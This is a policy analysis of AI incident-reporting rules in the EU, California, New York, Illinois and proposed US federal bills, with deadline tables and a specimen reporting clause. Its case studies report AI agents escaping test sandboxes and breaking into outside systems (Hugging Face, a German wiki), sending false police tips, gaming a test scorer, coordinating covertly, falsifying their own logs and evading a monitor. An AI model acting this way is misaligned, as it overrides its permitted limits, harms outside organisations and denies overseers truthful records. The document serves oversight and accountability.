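EU law imposes two separate reporting duties. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice does, so only developers that sign the Code have promised fixed deadlines. Article 73 of the Act puts a similar duty on companies that supply high-risk systems, such as the CV-screening tool. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains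 how to apply that article but doesn't cover general-purpose models.

Under the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights

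The Code adds a category of its own, serious cybersecurity breaches, which includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights.

California, New York and Illinois all define a "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* sets out its four kinds:

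- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm, which means roughly more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

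Stolen weights alone are therefore not reportable in any of the three states. Somebody has to die or be injured as a result.

| Rule | What triggers a report | When the clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | Required contents | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Commitment 9 | The Act's four kinds of harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach | When the developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest; updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, the model and evidence of its role, response, advice to authorities; later the root cause and related patterns | No duty to publish |
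| AI Act, Article 73 (draft guidance) | The Act's four kinds of harm, from a high-risk system | When the supplier learns of the incident | 2 days for infrastructure or widespread infringements, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Commission's draft template; an incomplete first report is allowed | No duty to publish |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | When the developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious physical injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority | Date, why the event qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | Reports exempt from public-records law; anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 |
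| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | When the developer decides that one has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services; 24-hour notice as in California | As in California; the office may add more by rule | Reports exempt from disclosure; summary from January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incident | When the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Emergency management agency and attorney general; 24-hour notice as in California | As in California | Summary from January 2029 |

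The three states require very little information in an incident report. A developer could meet California's requirements, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, in one paragraph. Arnold and Llerena list what such a paragraph would leave out, including how the company detected the event, how long that took, and whether it had seen anything similar before. New York can close this gap without a new law. Its new office may write rules that require more information after an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The EU's Code already calls for much more, lets developers say what they don't yet know, and states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

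When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. In California, a company could argue that it hasn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers agree that the event meets every part of the definition. New York and Illinois leave less room for this argument, because the deadline there starts once the company has facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. Under the Code, a developer must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm.

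Under these laws, reporting deadlines start only once the developer becomes aware of the event. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months, but almost all of it came before detection and so would not have counted toward any of these deadlines. A company that monitors its models less closely therefore has later deadlines, and has none for events it never learns of.

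### One Monday in January, and three outcomes

Suppose that at 10 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027 the developer with $50 billion in turnover learns that its model took part in a serious breach of another company's systems. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is far below $1 billion. The developer has signed the Code.

The developer must send the AI Office a first report within five days, by Saturday 16 January. The Code counts "business days" for updated Model Reports but plain "days" here, so the weekend shouldn't extend the deadline. If the developer files on the Saturday, an update is due by 13 February and another by 13 March. If it resolves the incident on 1 March, it can skip the second update, and the final report is due by 30 April. The Code defines "resolved" to mean that the developer has repaired the harm where possible and dealt with the risk that the incident revealed.

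The three states require a report only if the model also deceived its developer in the way their definition describes. Article 73 doesn't apply, because the developer doesn't supply a high-risk system.

Now suppose the model escaped its developer's control and attacked a hospital, and a patient died when the hospital's computers stopped. The Code allows ten days to report a death, until Thursday 21 January, but the five-day deadline for the breach still falls on the 16th. If the attack also destroyed patient records beyond recovery, the two-day deadline for infrastructure, Wednesday 13 January, might apply. The draft guidance on Article 73, which uses the same words, gives the permanent loss of patient data as an example of irreversible disruption. The deadline would be 10 a.m. on Thursday 14 January in New York and Illinois, and Tuesday 26 January in California. If other patients were in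 imminent danger, the developer would have to tell the police or another suitable authority by 10 a.m. on Tuesday 12 January.

A fatal Spanish-language dosing error would still be reportable only in the EU, because the developer would not have lost control of the model.

| Rule | Breach, nobody hurt | Model escapes control, one patient dies | Wrong drug dose, one patient dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | 16 January | 16 January for the breach, 21 January for the death | 21 January |
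| Article 73 | No report due | No report due | No report due |
| California | No report due | 26 January | No report due |
| New York and Illinois | No report due | 14 January, 10 a.m. | No report due |

The hospital case is less certain than the table suggests. If a criminal customer had directed the attack, the developer could argue that it never lost control of the model, since the model did what its user wanted. One death is also far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The developer could therefore avoid reporting the death to any state.

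Discrimination by the CV-screening tool would also be reportable, though one unfair rejection would not be enough. The draft guidance limits reports on fundamental rights to infringements that interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale, and its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. The company that sells the tool would have 15 days to report under Article 73, which will probably apply from December 2027. The developer might also have to report under the Code if it knew enough to suspect that its model was involved, which is a reason for the customer's contract to require the customer to warn the developer.

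### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from attacking real targets and confined them to an isolated environment. Without being told to, the models got out, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

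Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and made it public on 16 July. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) records that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and service credentials. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events but could not tell whose model was responsible, according to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Under the Code, OpenAI's reporting period would have started when it connected the attack to its own test, and the public doesn't know exactly when that was.

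OpenAI also notified the EU authorities. It had signed the Code, whose cybersecurity category covers cyberattacks even if nobody is hurt. Bastians and Herbosch, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), argue that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. One reason for doubt is that the Act doesn't include the Code's cybersecurity category. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that a break-in that did little damage is not one of the four harms listed in the Act.

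California reached the opposite result. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office added that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Arnold and Llerena had come to a similar, more tentative view in July. Nobody was injured and the damage was limited, which ruled out three of the four kinds of incident. For the last one, deception, the breach had to pass three tests:

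- **Did the models deceive OpenAI?** Perhaps, but on the facts then public, they might simply have used every means available to finish the task.
- **Did this happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour?** Arguably yes. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, and an attack on a real company was no part of the plan.
- **Did it show materially increased catastrophic risk?** This was the hardest to meet, because the event was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage.

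In late August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. That evidence of deception makes the first test much easier to meet than it looked when Snow spoke. The third test is still arguable, but a model that hides its actions while attacking a real company seems to me fairly good evidence of increased risk. The case was probably closer than the official statement implied.

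Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. California can still act without a report, and its attorney general has announced an investigation, but he knew to open one because the two companies had gone public.

### Whether the rules cover testing and internal use

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* blames another feature of the state law, which it reads as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only deception, and only in tests designed to bring it out. The other three kinds of incident have no exception for testing, and the report form includes a question about whether internal use was involved. If the models had injured somebody at Hugging Face, California would have been entitled to a report even if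 it happened during a test. The breach fell outside the law mainly because it did not cause the amount of harm the law requires.

In the EU, the duty to report incidents may not cover models that are still being tested. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. According to MLex (2026), lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether the law needs an update, because the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions and it is unclear how the law applies when a model escapes from a closed test. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank CEP, notes that the reporting duty in Article 55 is also tied to market access. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that OpenAI has said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research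 model it never released.

There are decent arguments on the other side. First, OpenAI said a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. If Sol was on the EU market at the time, OpenAI already had duties for it. Second, the exemption exists to protect research, and an attack on an outside company's live systems is hard to describe as research on a model. Third, signatories to the Code promise to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which expressly includes development before release. This third argument is the strongest against OpenAI, but it is the weakest against companies that haven't signed the Code, because a voluntary code can't extend the Act to them.

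OpenAI's second report to the Commission concerns its agents' takeover of a dormant German-language wiki for about two months. The agents wrote some 18,000 posts there and used it to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The Commission won't say when it received the report, although the Act requires reporting without undue delay. The Next Web concludes that no obvious deadline applied, because nobody has shown any measurable harm. The Commission's wider inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic may settle some of these questions.

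In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier, to require monitoring for serious incidents while developers are training and evaluating models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, replied that this would push costs onto smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition, though he allowed that the safeguards might be needed anyway. His objection has some force, since SB 53's reporting duty applies to developers regardless of revenue once their models pass the computing threshold. It is much weaker against reporting alone, because a developer that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations can also afford to file a short notice when that model attacks someone.

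### The case for reporting near misses

In September 2026 GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommended that reporting regimes make near-miss reports compulsory, cover events during training, evaluation and internal use, and test safe harbours for companies that report early. It notes that the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies whose systems the models entered, and developers that chose to speak. None of these sources can be relied on to disclose incidents, and a developer that kept quiet about a model's failed escape attempt would probably have broken no law.

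A harm-based rule also produces reports too late to be useful. If one escape in a hundred hurts somebody badly enough to be reportable, there is about a 60% chance (0.99^50) that the authority will have heard nothing after 50 escapes. If those escapes were split evenly among five developers, each would see only ten. With near-miss reports, the authority could compare all 50 cases and look for safeguards that had failed repeatedly.

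Arnold and Llerena also object to the logic of the current state laws, which require a report only after someone has established that a model deceived its developer or that an event shows increased catastrophic risk. Nobody can establish these things without investigating, and a report is supposed to help establish them.

The EU already takes near misses into account, but indirectly. A signatory may have to reassess a model's risks because of them, and its report on a serious incident must include any related pattern, such as data on near misses. If no serious incident follows, the signatory doesn't have to report the near misses.

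### Too many reports, unclear triggers and lawsuits

The Commission's draft guidance defends a high threshold by arguing that authorities would otherwise receive information on incidents that need no action or attention from them. Whether this would happen depends on how a near miss is defined. The imaginary developer has about 1,000 serious policy violations a day. If every harmless one counted as a near miss, it would file some 365,000 reports a year. Reading them at half an hour each would take about 180,000 hours, a year's work for roughly 100 officials. If a near miss meant only a case where a model acted without permission on somebody else's system, one person could probably read all the reports.

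Combined and periodic reports would cut the reporting load further. The Code lets a developer cover several similar incidents in one report. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for events that need no urgent response, and would let companies combine and anonymise some of them. A developer could report the few alarming near misses individually and send a quarterly count of the rest.

Vagueness is a harder problem, since "could have caused harm" describes almost anything. In October 2026 three US agencies, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, published narrower wording in voluntary guidance for developers. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A control near miss is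 an event that made such an incident imminent or reasonably foreseeable. Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over two separate months. Nobody processed them, and the State Department said its systems were never compromised. No state law would treat this as a critical safety incident, but it looks a lot like a control incident.

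Under this wording, a company can still dispute what is "significant". The definition also leaves out cases in which an attacker was the main cause, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent read. Excluding these cases makes sense for research, because a hijacked model and a disobedient one need different fixes, but it would be a mistake in a reporting law, since a developer often can't tell which problem it has until it has investigated.

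Hoefer's main worry is legal exposure. A candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is the evidence a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. The families suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge rely heavily on claims about what its staff knew and recommended. Lawyers will shorten incident reports if honest ones make lawsuits easier to win.

The existing protections only partly address this. The Code's statement that a report admits no wrongdoing doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in it. California exempts reports from public-records requests, but that doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy. GovAI's safe harbour could go further, depending on what it covers. If it shielded a company from liability for the harm itself, a careless developer could escape responsibility by filing first. A safer, narrower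 version would waive penalties for the near miss, and for a late or incomplete first report, as long as the company told the truth and fixed the cause. Victims could still sue over actual harm, using evidence from outside the report.

Fast reporting also distracts from the response, because the engineers who understand an event are the ones trying to stop it. Arnold and Llerena would require only a simple notice at first, with the details to follow once the company has the event under control. This seems right, and the Code's sequence of first report, updates and final report already comes close to it.

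### Where the federal bills stand

Three bills in the House would create a federal duty to report incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, fits the summer's events best. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* reports that the Department of Commerce would designate the most capable models, and their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. Reportable events include attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, stolen weights, and dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to attack critical infrastructure, even if no harm occurred. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious events within 48 hours. Companies could file a first report in good faith and complete it later. The bill would probably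 have covered the Hugging Face breach if Commerce had designated the models involved and the bill applied to unreleased ones.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran introduced with the California Democrat Ted Lieu two days after OpenAI disclosed its breach, would probably not have covered that breach. The bill gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order them to slow or shut down a system. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

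The FRONTIER Act is the broadest bill, with incident reports, published risk plans and independent reviews. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September the bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. The bill's effect on state reporting rules is unsettled because the promised rewrite that would keep stricter state laws has not yet appeared as bill text.

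Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That makes a reporting law more likely to pass Congress. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member voted, so with those seats Democrats would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The president prefers self-policing and in September signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). But the White House does want to hear about incidents. In October its AI task force said developers must disclose them immediately, and it put a defence official in charge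 of designing the process.

Voluntary federal guidance could still gain legal force through state law. SB 53 allows California's emergency office to designate a federal guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the law's own. A developer may then choose to follow the federal document instead, and would break California law if it failed to meet that document's standards. The October guidance would need clear reporting rules to qualify, and California would not have to designate it.

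### A specimen clause

A vague version might read:

> We will notify the relevant authorities of significant safety incidents in a timely manner, in line with applicable law.

The last phrase promises only what the law already requires. A checkable version would be:

> We will report any event in which our model contributed to a death, a serious injury, a serious cybersecurity breach or another harm that the EU Code lists. We will also report any event in which our model acted without permission on someone else's system, even if it caused no harm. Both rules apply to released models, to models in training or testing, and to our own internal use. Any employee who suspects such an event will enter it in our incident log within four hours, and our deadlines run from that entry. Within 24 hours we will tell the owner of any affected system and, if anyone's life or physical safety is in immediate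 danger, the police or another suitable authority. Within 48 hours we will send the same first report to the EU AI Office and to the responsible authorities in California, New York and Illinois. It will include when the event began, when we logged it, which model was involved, the known harm, what we have done and what we do not yet know. We will update it every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the event. Only our Chief Risk Officer may decide that a logged event is not reportable, and must record the reason within the same 48 hours. The board's safety committee will review these decisions every quarter. Each quarter we will also send the four authorities a count of other near misses, by type. Every six months we will publish the number of events logged and reported, the median time from event to log entry and from log entry to report, and every deadline we missed.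 If a report is late, we will suspend the test or feature involved until we have sent it.

The 48-hour deadline meets every fixed deadline in the comparison except the 24-hour notices, which a separate sentence covers. With a single deadline, staff don't have to decide in the first hours of an emergency which of five legal definitions applies. Because the clock starts at the log entry, the company can't gain time while its lawyers debate the definition. An employee could still delay the entry, but an auditor can check for this by comparing the log with internal messages.

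The clause would have required reports on the Hugging Face breach, the German wiki and the visa applications. It could not have made anyone notice the Philadelphia tip sooner, but readers could tell from the published median time between event and log entry whether detection was usually that slow. The company takes on some legal risk by reporting events that no law requires it to report. It can reduce that risk by stating in each report, as the Code does, that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it can't eliminate the risk until a legislature passes a safe harbour.

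## Investigating an incident, fixing the cause and withdrawing a model

A developer has to send its first incident report within days, but finding out why a model misbehaved can take weeks. In the summer of 2026, two developers had to correct their first explanations. OpenAI said in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a test, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Outside researchers concluded in August that the models had mostly been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Anthropic at first described break-ins by its models as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, and withdrew that description six weeks later.

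A promise to investigate therefore has to cover the work that follows the first report. The developer has to save the records, limit the harm and tell the people affected. It then has to find the cause, look for similar cases, fix the fault, check the fix and publish what it learned. If the fault is serious, it may also have to withdraw the model.

### Saving the records while limiting the harm

Stopping a model quickly can make it harder to study. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and barred its own researchers from using it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the main outside study of the incident, the investigators couldn't query the model, so they couldn't rerun it under changed conditions to see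 what had caused its behavior. A developer can avoid this by keeping the model on an isolated system that only investigators can access.

The records also need protection from the model. METR estimated that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the 1,300 or so transcripts it examined. The cases it found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the test machines had reset themselves. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held the hidden message board they used to coordinate, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have changed it in any way that mattered. Copying each record, as the model worked, to a store that no model could alter would have removed the doubt.

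How long a developer should keep records depends on what they contain. Under the earlier monitoring plan, the developer deletes ordinary conversations after about 30 days to protect users. Test runs contain no customers' conversations, so a developer can keep them for years. It may need to, because incidents can go unnoticed for months. In August 2026, Anthropic found a break-in that one of its models had committed in January.

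Some records are lost through a simple mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes platforms on which about 50,000 outside workers gave feedback on Anthropic's models. The company's weapons classifiers didn't run on that traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so staff could find dangerous exchanges only by going back to the raw transcripts. A developer can catch this kind of failure by sending a harmless test violation through every channel each month and checking that it appears in the log.

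### Telling the people affected

The developer is often the only party that knows an incident happened. Anthropic's dates come from its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its own September update, and The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

| What the models did | When | Anthropic found it | Told those affected | Told the public |
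|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into three organisations during hacking tests | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three reached by 30 July) | 30 July |
| Broke into outside systems in a fourth test | January 2026 | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins, and the Philadelphia police found the tip in their spam records only after Anthropic contacted them. Once it knew of the incidents, Anthropic took three days, spanning a weekend, to contact the organisations. It took nine days to contact the police, although they were a single recipient and easy to find. Each incident had gone undetected for far longer than Anthropic then took to make contact.

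Different people need different information after an incident. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* suggests that the public may need to know whether the developer has paused access, who is reviewing the incident and when the next update will come. Independent evaluators and officials may need much more. Details that would let someone repeat an attack should go only to those who have to act on them. The owner of an affected system needs to know what the model accessed and copied, so that it can change passwords and warn its own customers.

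### Finding the cause

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices across three visits. They had the transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had used the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task.

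The test was part of the cause. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the way the instructions require. Agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led them to the shared system where they found each other.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar weakness in its own testing. According to its *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the institute identified 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, though the institute knows of no real-world harm. In October AISI published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack. Cyber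 Daily, an Australian security news site, reports that the tasks had no apparent solution because the testers had set them up wrongly, and that the testers had assumed a model with alignment training didn't need to be told not to manipulate people.

In at least two of Anthropic's incidents, the model couldn't reach its intended target either. So three organisations learned separately, within about two months, that a broken task can lead a model to look for a workaround.

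A broken task explains why a model went looking, but not why it was willing to harm outsiders. Investigators can study that willingness by replaying the incident from a chosen point in the model's record, with one fact changed, to see whether it acts differently. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. When the replay included clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 mostly carried on when staff made it clearer that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

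These replays suggest that clearer instructions would have helped with Opus 4.7 but much less with Mythos 5, which also needed technical barriers. Without replays, a developer might have applied the same fix to both.

A model's account of its reasons is weak evidence of why it acted. Anthropic's July explanation relied on Claude's written reasoning, which described the real internet as a simulation. In September Anthropic said it should have avoided such strong claims about what the model believed. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to identify the system as real when staff showed them the same evidence without the earlier context. The company now attributes the model's behavior to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

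Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. To test a broader suspicion, that flawed training tasks teach models to cheat, it deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that this model attacked simulated outside systems and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. None of the company's public models misbehaved to that degree in the same simulations. This is good evidence that flawed tasks can cause severe misbehaviour, but not that they caused the incidents. Anthropic later found that biased reasoning did not increase during training, which suggests that its training tasks did not directly reward such reasoning.

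### Looking for similar cases

When one model breaks into outside systems, the developer has to find out whether other models did the same. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because the search left out a set of runs that staff didn't realise had internet access. Staff found that incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

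Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding four known cases again is a weak test of a search. A search that caught only 47% of such cases would still find all four about one time in twenty (0.47^4 is about 0.05), and its designers already knew what those four looked like. A better test is to hide invented incidents among the records. If staff plant 60 and the search finds them all, the developer can be 95% confident that the search catches at least 95% of cases of that kind.

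What a developer searches for matters just as much. The model sent the false tip in July, but it came to light on 28 September, almost three weeks after Anthropic reported on its wide search. A search for break-ins could easily miss a form submitted on a public website. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* summarises the milder events that Anthropic then listed in its October report. Claude models had submitted real government forms, run commands on a university's server and obtained public data without paying the fee. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish its task.

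The mild and serious cases share that habit, so a search should look for the behaviour as well as the damage. Customer complaints can also help. Many companies already collect user complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws, which partly serve as incident records, according to an article published by the AI Incident Database.

### Checking that the fix works

Anthropic paused its hacking tests after its July incidents and restarted them only under new conditions. If a model tries to escape its test environment, a classifier now blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers have to confirm that the environment is sealed, the task is solvable and the prompt states which systems are off limits. Anthropic also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, and some were still waiting for review at the end of August.

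These measures were too narrow at first, because the rule against internet access covered only hacking tests, and other tests still visited live websites. The Philadelphia tip came from a test in which the model invented and performed example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions barred it from logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not cover ordinary forms. Anthropic ended that test after finding the tip and added a further check for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. It did not cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until October.

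A developer needs to test whether its fix worked. Anthropic rebuilt parts of its incidents as simulations and ran several models through them. In one simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The improvement is large, but 30% is still far too high for a model that might reach a real system. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

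If the harmful behaviour does not recur in ten replays, its true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 replays without a recurrence. Since the original Anthropic runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, staff would usually replay only the part before the harmful step.

Anthropic also checked whether its safeguards would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three main attacks. But a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. A monitor built after an incident ought to catch that incident, so the developer should also test it on cases its designers have never seen.

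Reviewers' mistakes can undo a good fix. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the tasks and reinstated the flagged ones only after repairs. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training. Logging dismissals and having a second person recheck a random sample would expose such mistakes sooner.

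### What an outside investigator needs

METR's study is the best public example of an outside investigation, but OpenAI controlled much of it. OpenAI set the period studied as 26 June to 13 July, although its researchers told METR that its models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May. Agents also went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The seven agreed questions didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards worked, whether the planned fixes would work, or whether anybody at OpenAI had noticed the warning signs in May and June.

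OpenAI could also remove non-public information. It let METR publish thirty extracts of the agents' raw reasoning, while METR's private report contained more than a hundred. METR says the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of its judgement calls.

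The transcripts were so long that METR had to let AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They overlooked a large amount of data in one case and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts in another, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it deliberately. A model from another developer would have had less in common with the models under investigation, but using one would have required OpenAI to share confidential records with a competitor.

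OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as METR's, and METR had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand. The company also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms. They give METR eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, with access to both records from outside the period of the incidents and employees who may share confidential information.

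These arrangements all depend on the developer's consent. GovAI recommends that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and specify which data developers must preserve. Developers would have to produce a plan for fixing each failure, and someone would check that they carried it out. GovAI also wants the lessons shared across the industry, which the EU's rules don't routinely require. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information through a private channel about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities, but it is unclear how this works in practice, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

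### How aviation does it

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with aviation and nuclear power as sectors that pose extreme risks to national security. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, is separate from the regulator, can demand evidence and decides for itself what to examine. Experts from the manufacturer and the airline work under its direction. The board cannot order a fix, but the Department of Transportation has to answer each recommendation addressed to it within 90 days, and the public can see which ones remain open. Courts cannot use the board's report as evidence in claims for damages, which makes it easier for people to speak frankly.

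Several of these rules would suit AI. An investigator free to choose the questions could have asked about the warning signs in May, and a public list of unfinished fixes would let customers see which problems a developer had left unresolved.

The comparison with air crashes is weaker on evidence. AI incidents can be harder to detect, and nobody noticed Anthropic's January break-in for about seven months. The records can also be less reliable, because OpenAI's agents tampered with their transcripts in a way that an aircraft can't tamper with its flight recorder. Investigators can often trace a crash to a part that engineers can replace, but Anthropic found no such single cause in its training. AI investigators do have the advantage that they can replay an incident hundreds of times at little risk, although the model may behave differently when it detects a replay.

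### Tracing an agent to its developer

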